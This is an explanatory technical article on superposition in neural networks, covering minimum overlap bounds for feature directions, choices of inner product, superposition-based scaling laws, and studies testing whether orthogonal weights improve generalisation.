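A language model probably uses many more features than its activations have dimensions, so their directions can't all be exactly perpendicular. Superposition is the hypothesis that the model fits them in by letting their directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with a toy model, which compresses n features into m dimensions and then tries to recover them:

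h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

yᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the strength of feature i, wᵢ is its direction and yᵢ is the recovered value. Most features are zero in any given input. If another feature j is active, it interferes with output i by adding (wᵢ · wⱼ)xⱼ to its input. A slightly negative bias bᵢ lets the ReLU remove small amounts of interference when feature i is absent.

Sharing dimensions helps if features are rarely active together. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) consider two features that point in opposite directions along the same axis. Suppose each is active 1% of the time, with a strength between 0 and 2. They interfere only when both are active, which happens once in 10,000 inputs. According to their formulas, adding the second feature to the axis removes about 100 times as much error as it creates.

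### The smallest possible overlap

To find the minimum overlap for n unit vectors in m dimensions, take their Gram matrix of dot products.

1. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n.
2. The vectors span at most m dimensions, so at most m eigenvalues are non-zero.
3. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is smallest when m of them are equal to n/m, which gives n²/m. This sum is also the sum of all the squared entries of the matrix.
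4. Subtracting the n diagonal entries leaves at least n²/m − n, spread over n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries.

The mean squared overlap is therefore at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

For 10,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, this is 0.0009, and its square root is 0.030. For random vectors in m = 1,000 dimensions, the mean squared overlap is 1/m = 0.001, and its square root is 0.032.

| Vectors in 1,000 dimensions | Smallest possible root-mean-square overlap | Random vectors |
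|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.0316 |
| 2,000 | 0.0224 | 0.0316 |
| 10,000 | 0.0300 | 0.0316 |
| 100,000 | 0.0315 | 0.0316 |

With ten times as many vectors as dimensions, even perfect training could reduce the typical overlap to only 5% below that of random vectors. Random vectors are also nearly orthogonal, although *Representational Capacity* (2026) describes near-orthogonality as "the geometric hallmark of superposition". Near-orthogonality alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything, so any measurement of it needs a random baseline.

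The spread of the overlaps can be more informative than their average. By the formula of Cai, Fan and Jiang, the largest overlap among 10,000 random vectors in 1,000 dimensions is about 0.19. Training could in principle bring this maximum much closer to 0.03. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) compared the longest feature vectors in the toy model with random vectors. When all features were about equally frequent, the overlaps of the trained vectors varied much less than those of the random vectors.

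A feature can also be readable without being nearly orthogonal to the others. For example, two features with directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) are only about 6 degrees apart. Dot products with the vectors (1, −10) and (0, 10) recover the features' strengths exactly, because each vector has a dot product of 1 with its own feature and 0 with the other. But these vectors are about ten times as long as the feature vectors, so they amplify noise about tenfold. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that different features must be approximately orthogonal if both the feature vectors and the vectors that read them have lengths near 1.

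### Which inner product to use

The training objective does not fix the angles between the unembeddings g(y), because the model's predictions depend only on the products f(x) · g(y). If we multiply the first coordinate of every g by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every f by 3, these products stay the same. But the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8.

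Park, Choe and Veitch therefore proposed a different measure in 2023, the causal inner product. They define it so that two concepts are perpendicular if they can vary independently. In practice, they subtract the average unembedding and then whiten the vectors, which makes the variance equal in all directions. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) motivates the measure by explaining that correlations in the data can distort ordinary angles.

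Some evidence supports such a correction. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) looked for features in a model's unembeddings with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each vector as a sum of a few learned directions. It found coherent features after whitening but none without it. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a shared dominant direction raises the ordinary cosine even between unrelated representations. With a different inner product, the angles between representations were centred near 90 degrees, and the most similar pairs were still mostly related in meaning.

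But whitening also makes orthogonality much less informative. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to categories such as "animal", which have no natural opposite. They found that the step from "animal" to "mammal" was perpendicular to the direction for "animal". *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated the analysis with other concepts and found similar results almost everywhere:

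- Joy was nearly perpendicular to sadness, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.
- Made-up categories filled with random objects showed the same pattern.
- So did a model whose unembeddings were random and untrained.

The derivation of the overlap bound helps to explain this. Whitening makes all the non-zero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix equal. If the whitened vectors have the same length, their mean squared overlap is then the smallest possible, whatever the tokens mean.

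Jiang and colleagues offer a reason to keep the ordinary inner product. Their theory predicts that gradient descent aligns each concept's direction among the text vectors with its direction among the token unembeddings. Stretching the unembeddings along an axis, and shrinking the text vectors along it to keep the model's predictions the same, would generally break this alignment. The training process may therefore single out one inner product, even though the model's predictions alone don't.

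Even a good measure of the angle between two features does not show whether they are the same. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) constructs two features with the same direction that are never active together, because one responds only to weak signals and the other only to strong ones. It also constructs two features with perpendicular directions that are always active together, at equal strength.

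### How overlap limits the loss

Liu and colleagues studied how the toy model's loss depends on the width m, using weight decay to control the amount of superposition.

With strong weight decay, the model represented only about m features, where m is its number of dimensions. The loss came from the features it did not represent, so it depended on how common they were. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss fell roughly as 1/m^(α−1).

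Reversing weight decay so that it pushed every vector toward length 1 made the model represent all the features. The loss then came from interference, which is proportional to the squared overlaps. These are about 1/m, so the loss fell roughly as 1/m for several quite different frequency distributions. It fell faster only when a few features were far more common than the others (α above about 1.5).

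This account of scaling differs from the earlier one by Ren and colleagues, in which a power law comes from learning features one after another and the exponent depends on the features' strengths.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with up to about 70 billion parameters, treating each token as a feature. The mean squared overlap between the unembedding vectors fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depended on model size fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04).

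The exponent agrees with the toy model, but neither measurement is strong evidence for the mechanism. Random unembeddings would also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. Wider language models are usually deeper and have more parameters, so the fit cannot isolate the effect of width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth contributes to the loss and suggest that its contribution might fall at a similar rate.

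Guo and colleagues investigated when the toy model represents all its features without the reversed weight decay. They used 10,000 equally common features, of which E = 50 were active in an average input. In narrow networks, some features had vectors of ordinary length while the others nearly vanished, although all were equally useful. As the width grew, the network represented more features, until it represented all of them at a critical width of order

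E log(n/E)

For these numbers, this is about 265, up to a constant factor.

The transition reflects a trade-off between leaving out a feature, which increases the loss by the same amount at any width, and including it, which adds interference that shrinks as 1/m. The loss depends only weakly on m below the critical width, but above it falls as 1/m and grows roughly as E².

Small overlaps between features can add up when many features are active at once. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, a typical overlap between two features is about 0.03, which is harmless for a single pair. With 50 features active, however, the formula of Guo and colleagues gives interference with a standard deviation of about 0.24, or about a quarter of the average feature strength of 1.

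If some features are more common than others, the common ones take up more of the representation space and have less interference. This lowers the total loss but raises the width needed to represent every feature. The theory barely covers features that tend to occur together, which are the clearest exceptions to near-orthogonality in language models.

### Overlap between related concepts

Overlap between directions can also be useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the toy model on real text instead of independent features. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage from Wikipedia. Words that often occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", ended up with overlapping directions. When both words are present, the overlap helps the network recover each of them.

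The network could hardly recover words associated with the Beatles when they appeared alone. But in 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the other words helped the network recover that word more accurately.

The correlations in the text also determined the shape of the arrangement. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the directions for the twelve months formed a circle. Lee and colleagues cite reports of similar circles for months and days of the week in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.

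These arrangements depend on the network's width. As Prieto and colleagues increased it, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared, but the Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern at that width.

Weight decay favours such overlaps. If every feature has its own vector of length about 1, the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. If the network instead uses the correlations between features to compress them into m dimensions, the total is only about m. This complements the result of Liu and colleagues, in whose model the features were independent and strong weight decay eliminated many of them.

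Language models show similar structure on a larger scale. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that groups of sparse-autoencoder features that occur together also lie closer together than they would if arranged at random. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a small set of features with human ratings and concluded that models align related features instead of keeping them as orthogonal as possible. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes such structural interference between related features from incidental interference, in which features overlap only because the model has too few dimensions.

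Circles can also form without correlations. Networks that learn modular addition arrange numbers in a circle, although every number occurs equally often with every other. Prieto and colleagues trace this circle to the sines and cosines that these networks use to add. Plotting the sine of an angle against its cosine gives a circle, whether or not features overlap. The network still answered 94% of the questions correctly when they kept only the dimensions that carried the sines and cosines, but only 3% when they removed those dimensions and kept the others.

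## Tests of whether orthogonal weights improve generalisation

Overlapping directions can be useful, as they are for related words, so orthogonality is not automatically an advantage. A direct test would change the angles between a network's neurons, keep everything else the same and measure the error on new data. Few studies come close to this. Most change the angles only indirectly, for example by changing the architecture or the scale of the starting weights.

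### How overlap enters an error bound

Jin, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *How does Weight Correlation Affect the Generalisation Ability of Deep Neural Networks?*, define the weight correlation ρ of a layer as the average size of the cosine between its neurons' weight vectors. They build it into a PAC-Bayes bound, which describes a network with randomly perturbed weights. The bound compares a prior distribution over the weights, fixed before training, with a posterior distribution that may depend on the data. For n training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

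average test loss ≤ average training loss + √[(KL + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))]

The averages are over the posterior, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the posterior is from the prior.

Both distributions are Gaussian here. The prior is centred on the starting weights and treats all weights as independent. The posterior is centred on the trained weights and gives the weights of any two neurons in a layer a correlation of ρ. For a layer with N neurons and N₀ inputs, this adds a term to KL that is proportional to

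−N₀ [(N − 1) ln(1 − ρ) + ln(1 + (N − 1)ρ)]

The term is zero at ρ = 0 and grows with ρ. With 100 neurons and 100 inputs, the expression is about 600 at ρ = 0.08 (the average for random vectors in 100 dimensions) and about 3,200 at ρ = 0.3.

The bound doesn't show that similar neurons cause errors on new data, because its extra term depends on the choice of posterior. Jin and colleagues set the cosine between two trained weight vectors, which measures whether they point the same way, equal to the posterior correlation, which measures whether random perturbations of the two vectors move together. But the theorem allows any posterior, including one that perturbs the neurons independently. With that posterior, the extra term disappears however similar the neurons are, although the average training loss may change.

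An earlier bound has a more direct link to angles. Xie, Deng and Xing (2015), in *On the Generalization Error Bounds of Neural Networks*, assume that every pair of neurons is very probably at least an angle θ apart. Weight vectors that are far apart cannot all respond strongly to the same input, which limits the size of the output. For m ReLU neurons, this limit is proportional to

√(1 + (m − 1) cos θ)

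For 1,000 neurons, the factor is 1 if they are all perpendicular, 5.6 if cos θ = 0.03, and 32 if they may all be parallel. A smaller range of outputs lowers the bound on estimation error, the part of the error caused by limited data.

But keeping neurons apart also restricts what the network can represent, so the bound on approximation error rises with θ. If the target is a sum of two h₄ neurons 60 degrees apart, two student neurons can match it exactly, but the best perpendicular pair leaves 28% of the target's variance unexplained. Xie and colleagues conclude that some intermediate angle gives the lowest total error.

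### Does weight correlation predict the error?

Jin and colleagues tested their measure on nine networks trained on CIFAR-10. The gap is the test loss minus the training loss.

| Network | Weight correlation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 0.273 | 0.93 |
| VGG19 | 0.274 | 0.68 |
| VGG16 | 0.275 | 0.55 |
| ResNet50 | 0.278 | 2.81 |
| Fully connected 2 | 0.296 | 2.35 |
| Fully connected 1 | 0.297 | 2.06 |
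| DenseNet121 | 0.357 | 1.44 |
| ResNet18 | 0.732 | 2.68 |
| ResNet34 | 0.733 | 2.55 |

Weight correlation and the distance the weights moved during training each put 24 of the 36 pairs of networks in the right order. A measure that combines the two gets 29 pairs right, more than any other measure tested.

However, the pairs that weight correlation ranks correctly all compare different types of network. In each of the seven pairs of the same type, the network with the higher correlation has the smaller gap. Most of these differences in correlation are too small to suggest a reverse effect, but the result means the positive association could come from any other difference between VGGs and ResNets.

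The combined measure does better within types, ordering five of the seven pairs correctly. But its correlation term also depends on layer size, so the term is larger for the second fully connected network than for the first, even though the second has a slightly lower correlation.

### Penalties for correlated neurons

Adding a penalty to the training loss is closer to a controlled experiment. In *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations* (2015), Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues noticed that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, and more data each reduced both overfitting and the covariance between neurons' activations. To test whether the link was causal, they introduced DeCov, a penalty equal to half the sum of the squared covariances between different neurons in a layer.

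One experiment with DeCov used images of two handwritten digits side by side. In the training images, a left digit from 0 to 4 always came with a right digit from 5 to 9. The test images had no such pattern, so a network that used one digit to guess the other would make mistakes. DeCov reduced the error on the right digit from 3.25% to 2.01%, while dropout reduced it to 2.61%. On the left digit, where the false clue was weaker, DeCov reduced the error from 2.06% to 1.26%. Weight decay did not help, so the benefit probably did not come from smaller weights alone.

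Cogswell and colleagues designed this task so that decorrelation was very likely to help. They also reported less overfitting on ordinary image datasets, where test accuracy almost always stayed the same or improved. But the penalty acts on activations and does not control the angles between weight vectors.

Part of the motivation for these tests came from averaging several predictors. If m estimates each have an error of variance 1, and any two errors have correlation c, the variance of their average is (1 + (m − 1)c)/m. For 100 estimates, this is 0.01 at c = 0 and about 0.11 at c = 0.1. *Minimizing Chebyshev Prototype Risk Magically Mitigates the Perils of Overfitting* (2024) also uses basic probability inequalities to argue that decorrelated features improve test performance. However, the averaging argument only requires the errors to be uncorrelated. The estimates should still vary together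 with the signal, and a penalty on all covariance discourages this too.

Later methods penalised the weights directly, which *Regularizing CNNs with Locally Constrained Decorrelations* (2016) describes as orders of magnitude faster than penalising activations. Jin and colleagues used the correlation term from their bound as a penalty and trained networks with and without it to about the same training loss. Some of their results, with VGG networks that they had narrowed to between four and eight channels per layer:

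| Dataset | Network | Weight correlation | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | VGG11 | 0.38 → 0.23 | 13.1% → 12.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | VGG19 | 0.35 → 0.17 | 11.6% → 11.4% |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 0.29 → 0.24 | 4.1% → 3.5% |
| MNIST | VGG16 | 0.50 → 0.31 | 1.4% → 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | 0.44 → 0.26 | 42.8% → 42.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | VGG11 | 0.41 → 0.25 | 29.0% → 28.7% |

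This experiment did change the angles between weight vectors, and the error usually fell. But the error changed by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points, which is similar to the stated uncertainty of 0.5 points on each error. Larger reductions in correlation also didn't always come with larger drops in error. The error fell by 0.2 points when the correlation in VGG19 was halved, and by 0.6 points after a much smaller reduction in the fully connected network.

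### A penalty that increased the overlap

Kim (2026), in *Geometric Regularization in MoEs*, tested an orthogonality penalty in a language model with about 130 million parameters. Each of the model's six layers contained eight subnetworks, called experts, and a router that chose two of them for each token. The penalty was the sum of the squared cosines between the experts' weight matrices, with each matrix flattened into one long vector.

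The penalty increased the overlap between experts' weights, which it was meant to reduce. The mean squared overlap rose from 0.00054 without the penalty to 0.00116 at a penalty strength of 0.01 and 0.00278 at 0.2. The overlap between the outputs of the two chosen experts stayed near 0.57 throughout.

Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, hardly changed in a consistent way. These are the results at a penalty strength of 0.001:

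| Text | Runs | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 5 | 5.94 ± 0.08 | 6.00 ± 0.32 |
| WikiText-103 | 3 | 3.76 ± 0.02 | 3.73 ± 0.05 |
| Penn Treebank | 3 | 6.17 ± 0.95 | 5.74 ± 1.11 |

Kim concludes that penalties of this kind are unreliable. The results are much weaker evidence about orthogonality itself, because the experiment never made the experts' weights more orthogonal. Kim suggests that the penalty interfered with training, but this doesn't explain why overlap rose as the penalty got stronger.

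Kim describes the weights without the penalty as already nearly orthogonal, but the trained experts' mean squared overlap was several hundred times what random matrices would have. Each matrix has about a million entries, so the mean squared overlap for random matrices would be about 0.000001.

The study does illustrate why perpendicular weights need not produce perpendicular outputs. Take two small linear experts:

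A = [1, 0; 0, 1] and B = [1, 0; 0, −1]

Two sets of weights can have a dot product of 1 − 1 = 0 when written out as vectors, yet turn the input (1, 0) into the same output. Across seven penalty strengths, Kim found a correlation of −0.29 between weight overlap and output overlap. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.86 to 0.59, is too wide to establish that the two overlaps are independent.

*Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a more favourable result from applying an orthogonality penalty to the latent vectors a language model uses for reasoning. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, a strong penalty slowed early progress but led to higher final accuracy. Without a penalty, accuracy levelled off sooner. The experiment varied orthogonality directly, but between latent vectors rather than neurons' weights.

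### Strong feature learning from meaningless labels

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, argue that common measures of feature learning capture how much a network's features change, not how useful they are. They trained networks on either true or randomly shuffled labels. No network can generalise from shuffled labels, so a measure that predicts generalisation should differ between the two cases.

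The first measure was the change in the tangent kernel during training. On CIFAR-10, it did not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones. On an artificial target that depended on eight of 30 binary inputs, it began to distinguish them at about 3,000 examples. But multiplying the network's output by 100, which makes training lazier, removed this difference without a corresponding change in the error on new data.

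Another measure depends directly on overlap. The feature dimensionality of neuron i is

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is its weight vector scaled to length 1. This is 1 for a neuron perpendicular to all the others, and 1/m if m neurons of equal length are parallel. In a four-layer network with 2,000 neurons per layer and 20,000 training examples, the test loss was 0.0000002 with true labels and 6.4 with shuffled ones. In the first layer, true labels produced the pattern one would expect from feature learning, in which a few neurons had clearly non-zero values and most were near zero. In the last layer, it was the shuffled labels that produced this pattern.

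Göring and colleagues changed the overlaps indirectly, by varying the labels, the amount of data and the output scale. Their experiments show that these overlaps are a poor general guide to generalisation, but they do not show how changing the overlaps alone would affect it.

### Over-alignment and over-fitting

Feature learning can also be too strong. In *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) multiplied a network's output by a constant c and adjusted the learning rate to compensate. With a smaller c, the features must change more to fit the data. They trained a VGG19 and three ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with many combinations of c and learning rate, until each network exceeded 99% training accuracy.

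Intermediate values of c gave the best test accuracy. For one network on CIFAR-100, the best accuracy was 53.57% at the usual c = 1 and 59.76% at c = 1/16, but it fell at smaller values. In another experiment, on generated pictures of dogs, the choice of c mattered more when the pictures varied in more ways.

Yeom and colleagues base their explanation on two Gaussian clusters centred at s and −s, and a two-layer ReLU network whose starting scale corresponds to c. As in the work of Min and colleagues on early alignment, neurons first turn toward the average of the training examples in their class. Smaller starting weights make the neurons align more closely with this average. But the average of a finite sample differs from the true centre s, so a perfectly aligned neuron retains the sampling error, which Yeom and colleagues call over-alignment. Larger starting weights let the classifier point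 further from the sample average, including toward s, but also make it more sensitive to chance features of the data, which is over-fitting.

For example, suppose s has length 1, the noise has standard deviation 0.5 in each direction, and the training average is 20 degrees away from s. A classifier aligned with that average misclassifies 3.0% of new data, compared with 2.3% for one aligned with s. With abundant data, the average approaches s, so over-alignment stops being a problem.

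Like Min and colleagues, the theory assumes that training examples overlap positively within a class and negatively between classes. It also relies on an approximation, supported by simulations, that the neurons hardly change direction after the early phase.

The harm from over-alignment does not show that orthogonal weights improve generalisation. Over-alignment does make neurons of the same class nearly parallel, but the harm comes from the direction they share, and a single neuron aligned with the training average would make the same errors. Yeom and colleagues also varied the output scale or the initial scale, not orthogonality.

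### Near-orthogonal weights found by guessing

Networks can also have nearly orthogonal weights and fit their training data without learning anything that generalises. This follows from a result in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares gradient descent with Guess & Check, which keeps drawing random weights until a set fits the training data.

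The task is to recover a low-rank matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The network represents the matrix as a product of weight matrices, sometimes with an activation between them. Alexander and colleagues prove that with no activation, or with one such as tanh, Guess & Check becomes no better than choosing random weights without looking at the data as the width grows. This is because the product approaches a matrix of independent Gaussian entries, so matching some measurements gives no information about others that are perpendicular to them.

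In networks with three or more layers, each weight vector in a middle layer has as many entries as the network is wide, so random weight vectors in a wide network are nearly orthogonal. They remain so even if we keep only the random networks that fit the data to within a fixed tolerance, because the probability of such a fit does not shrink to zero as the width grows. Near-orthogonality and a good fit are therefore not enough for generalisation.

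Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so if the true matrix also has rank one, a deep linear network found by guessing usually generalises. The proof of this also requires rescaling the weights and suitable measurements. In experiments on 5 × 5 matrices with 15 measurements, using linear and tanh activations, gradient descent from small weights generalised well at every width and depth tested. The study varied width, depth and the search method, and none of its results comes from choosing more or less orthogonal weights.

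### When overlap between examples lowers the bound

Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, derive a bound from overlaps between training examples instead of neurons. They represent each example by its gradient vector, which lists how the network's output on that example would change with each weight. In the simplest case, the bound depends on the effective dimension

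D = Σⱼ (μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ))²

where λ is the strength of weight decay and the μ's are the eigenvalues of the average of g gᵀ over the gradient vectors g. For 100 vectors of length 1 and λ = 0.01, D is 25 if they are all perpendicular and about 1 if they are all parallel. For a given training loss and noise level, a smaller D gives a lower bound on the gap between training and test loss. Orthogonality makes this bound worse, because noise in one label affects many examples less when they share a gradient direction and their noise can average out.

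In a test with 4,096 examples and 51,712 weights, training reduced D from 12.6 to 3.5 at λ = 0.01. Kharel and colleagues also calculated a simplified score from the trained networks in six settings, four artificial and two with real data, and it was 1.6 to 2.9 times the observed gap. These tests used new inputs, whereas the theorem covers only new noise at the same inputs. They also compared datasets and training stages without separately controlling the overlap between neurons.

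### Coverage of the target's directions

Defenders of orthogonality can reply that these studies measure the wrong thing. The important property may be coverage, meaning whether the neurons together capture all the directions that the target depends on. Orthogonality would then be a sign of coverage in some networks but misleading in others.

Suppose the target is h₄(v₁ · x) + h₄(v₂ · x), with v₁ and v₂ perpendicular, and the student has h₄ neurons with the best possible outgoing weights:

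| Student's neurons | Mean overlap between neurons | Share of the target missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two, perpendicular to each other and to both targets | 0 | 100% |
| Two, both aligned with v₁ | 1 | 50% |
| Two, one aligned with each target | 0 | 0% |
| Four, two aligned with each target | 0.33 | 0% |

Zero overlap occurs with both the best and the worst result. Pushing neurons apart can help in the second case, where one neuron duplicates another instead of learning a missing feature. But the penalty only pushes neurons away from each other, not toward v₂. In the fourth case, the penalty has nothing to improve. This could explain why penalties sometimes help and sometimes do nothing.

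The proofs that feature learning needs fewer examples than kernel methods fit this account, since the advantage comes from finding the target's directions. Experiments by Göring and colleagues provide some support. One of their measures, the number of the strongest last-layer features needed to reproduce the network's own output, did not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones. When they replaced the network's output with the true target, the measure closely followed the error on new data as the training set grew.

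That version requires knowing the target, which is rarely possible outside artificial tasks. It also nearly measures generalisation itself, because a network whose strongest features reproduce the target has already learned most of it. A more precise test would hold coverage fixed and vary only the overlap between neurons, for example by adding duplicates of neurons already aligned with a target.
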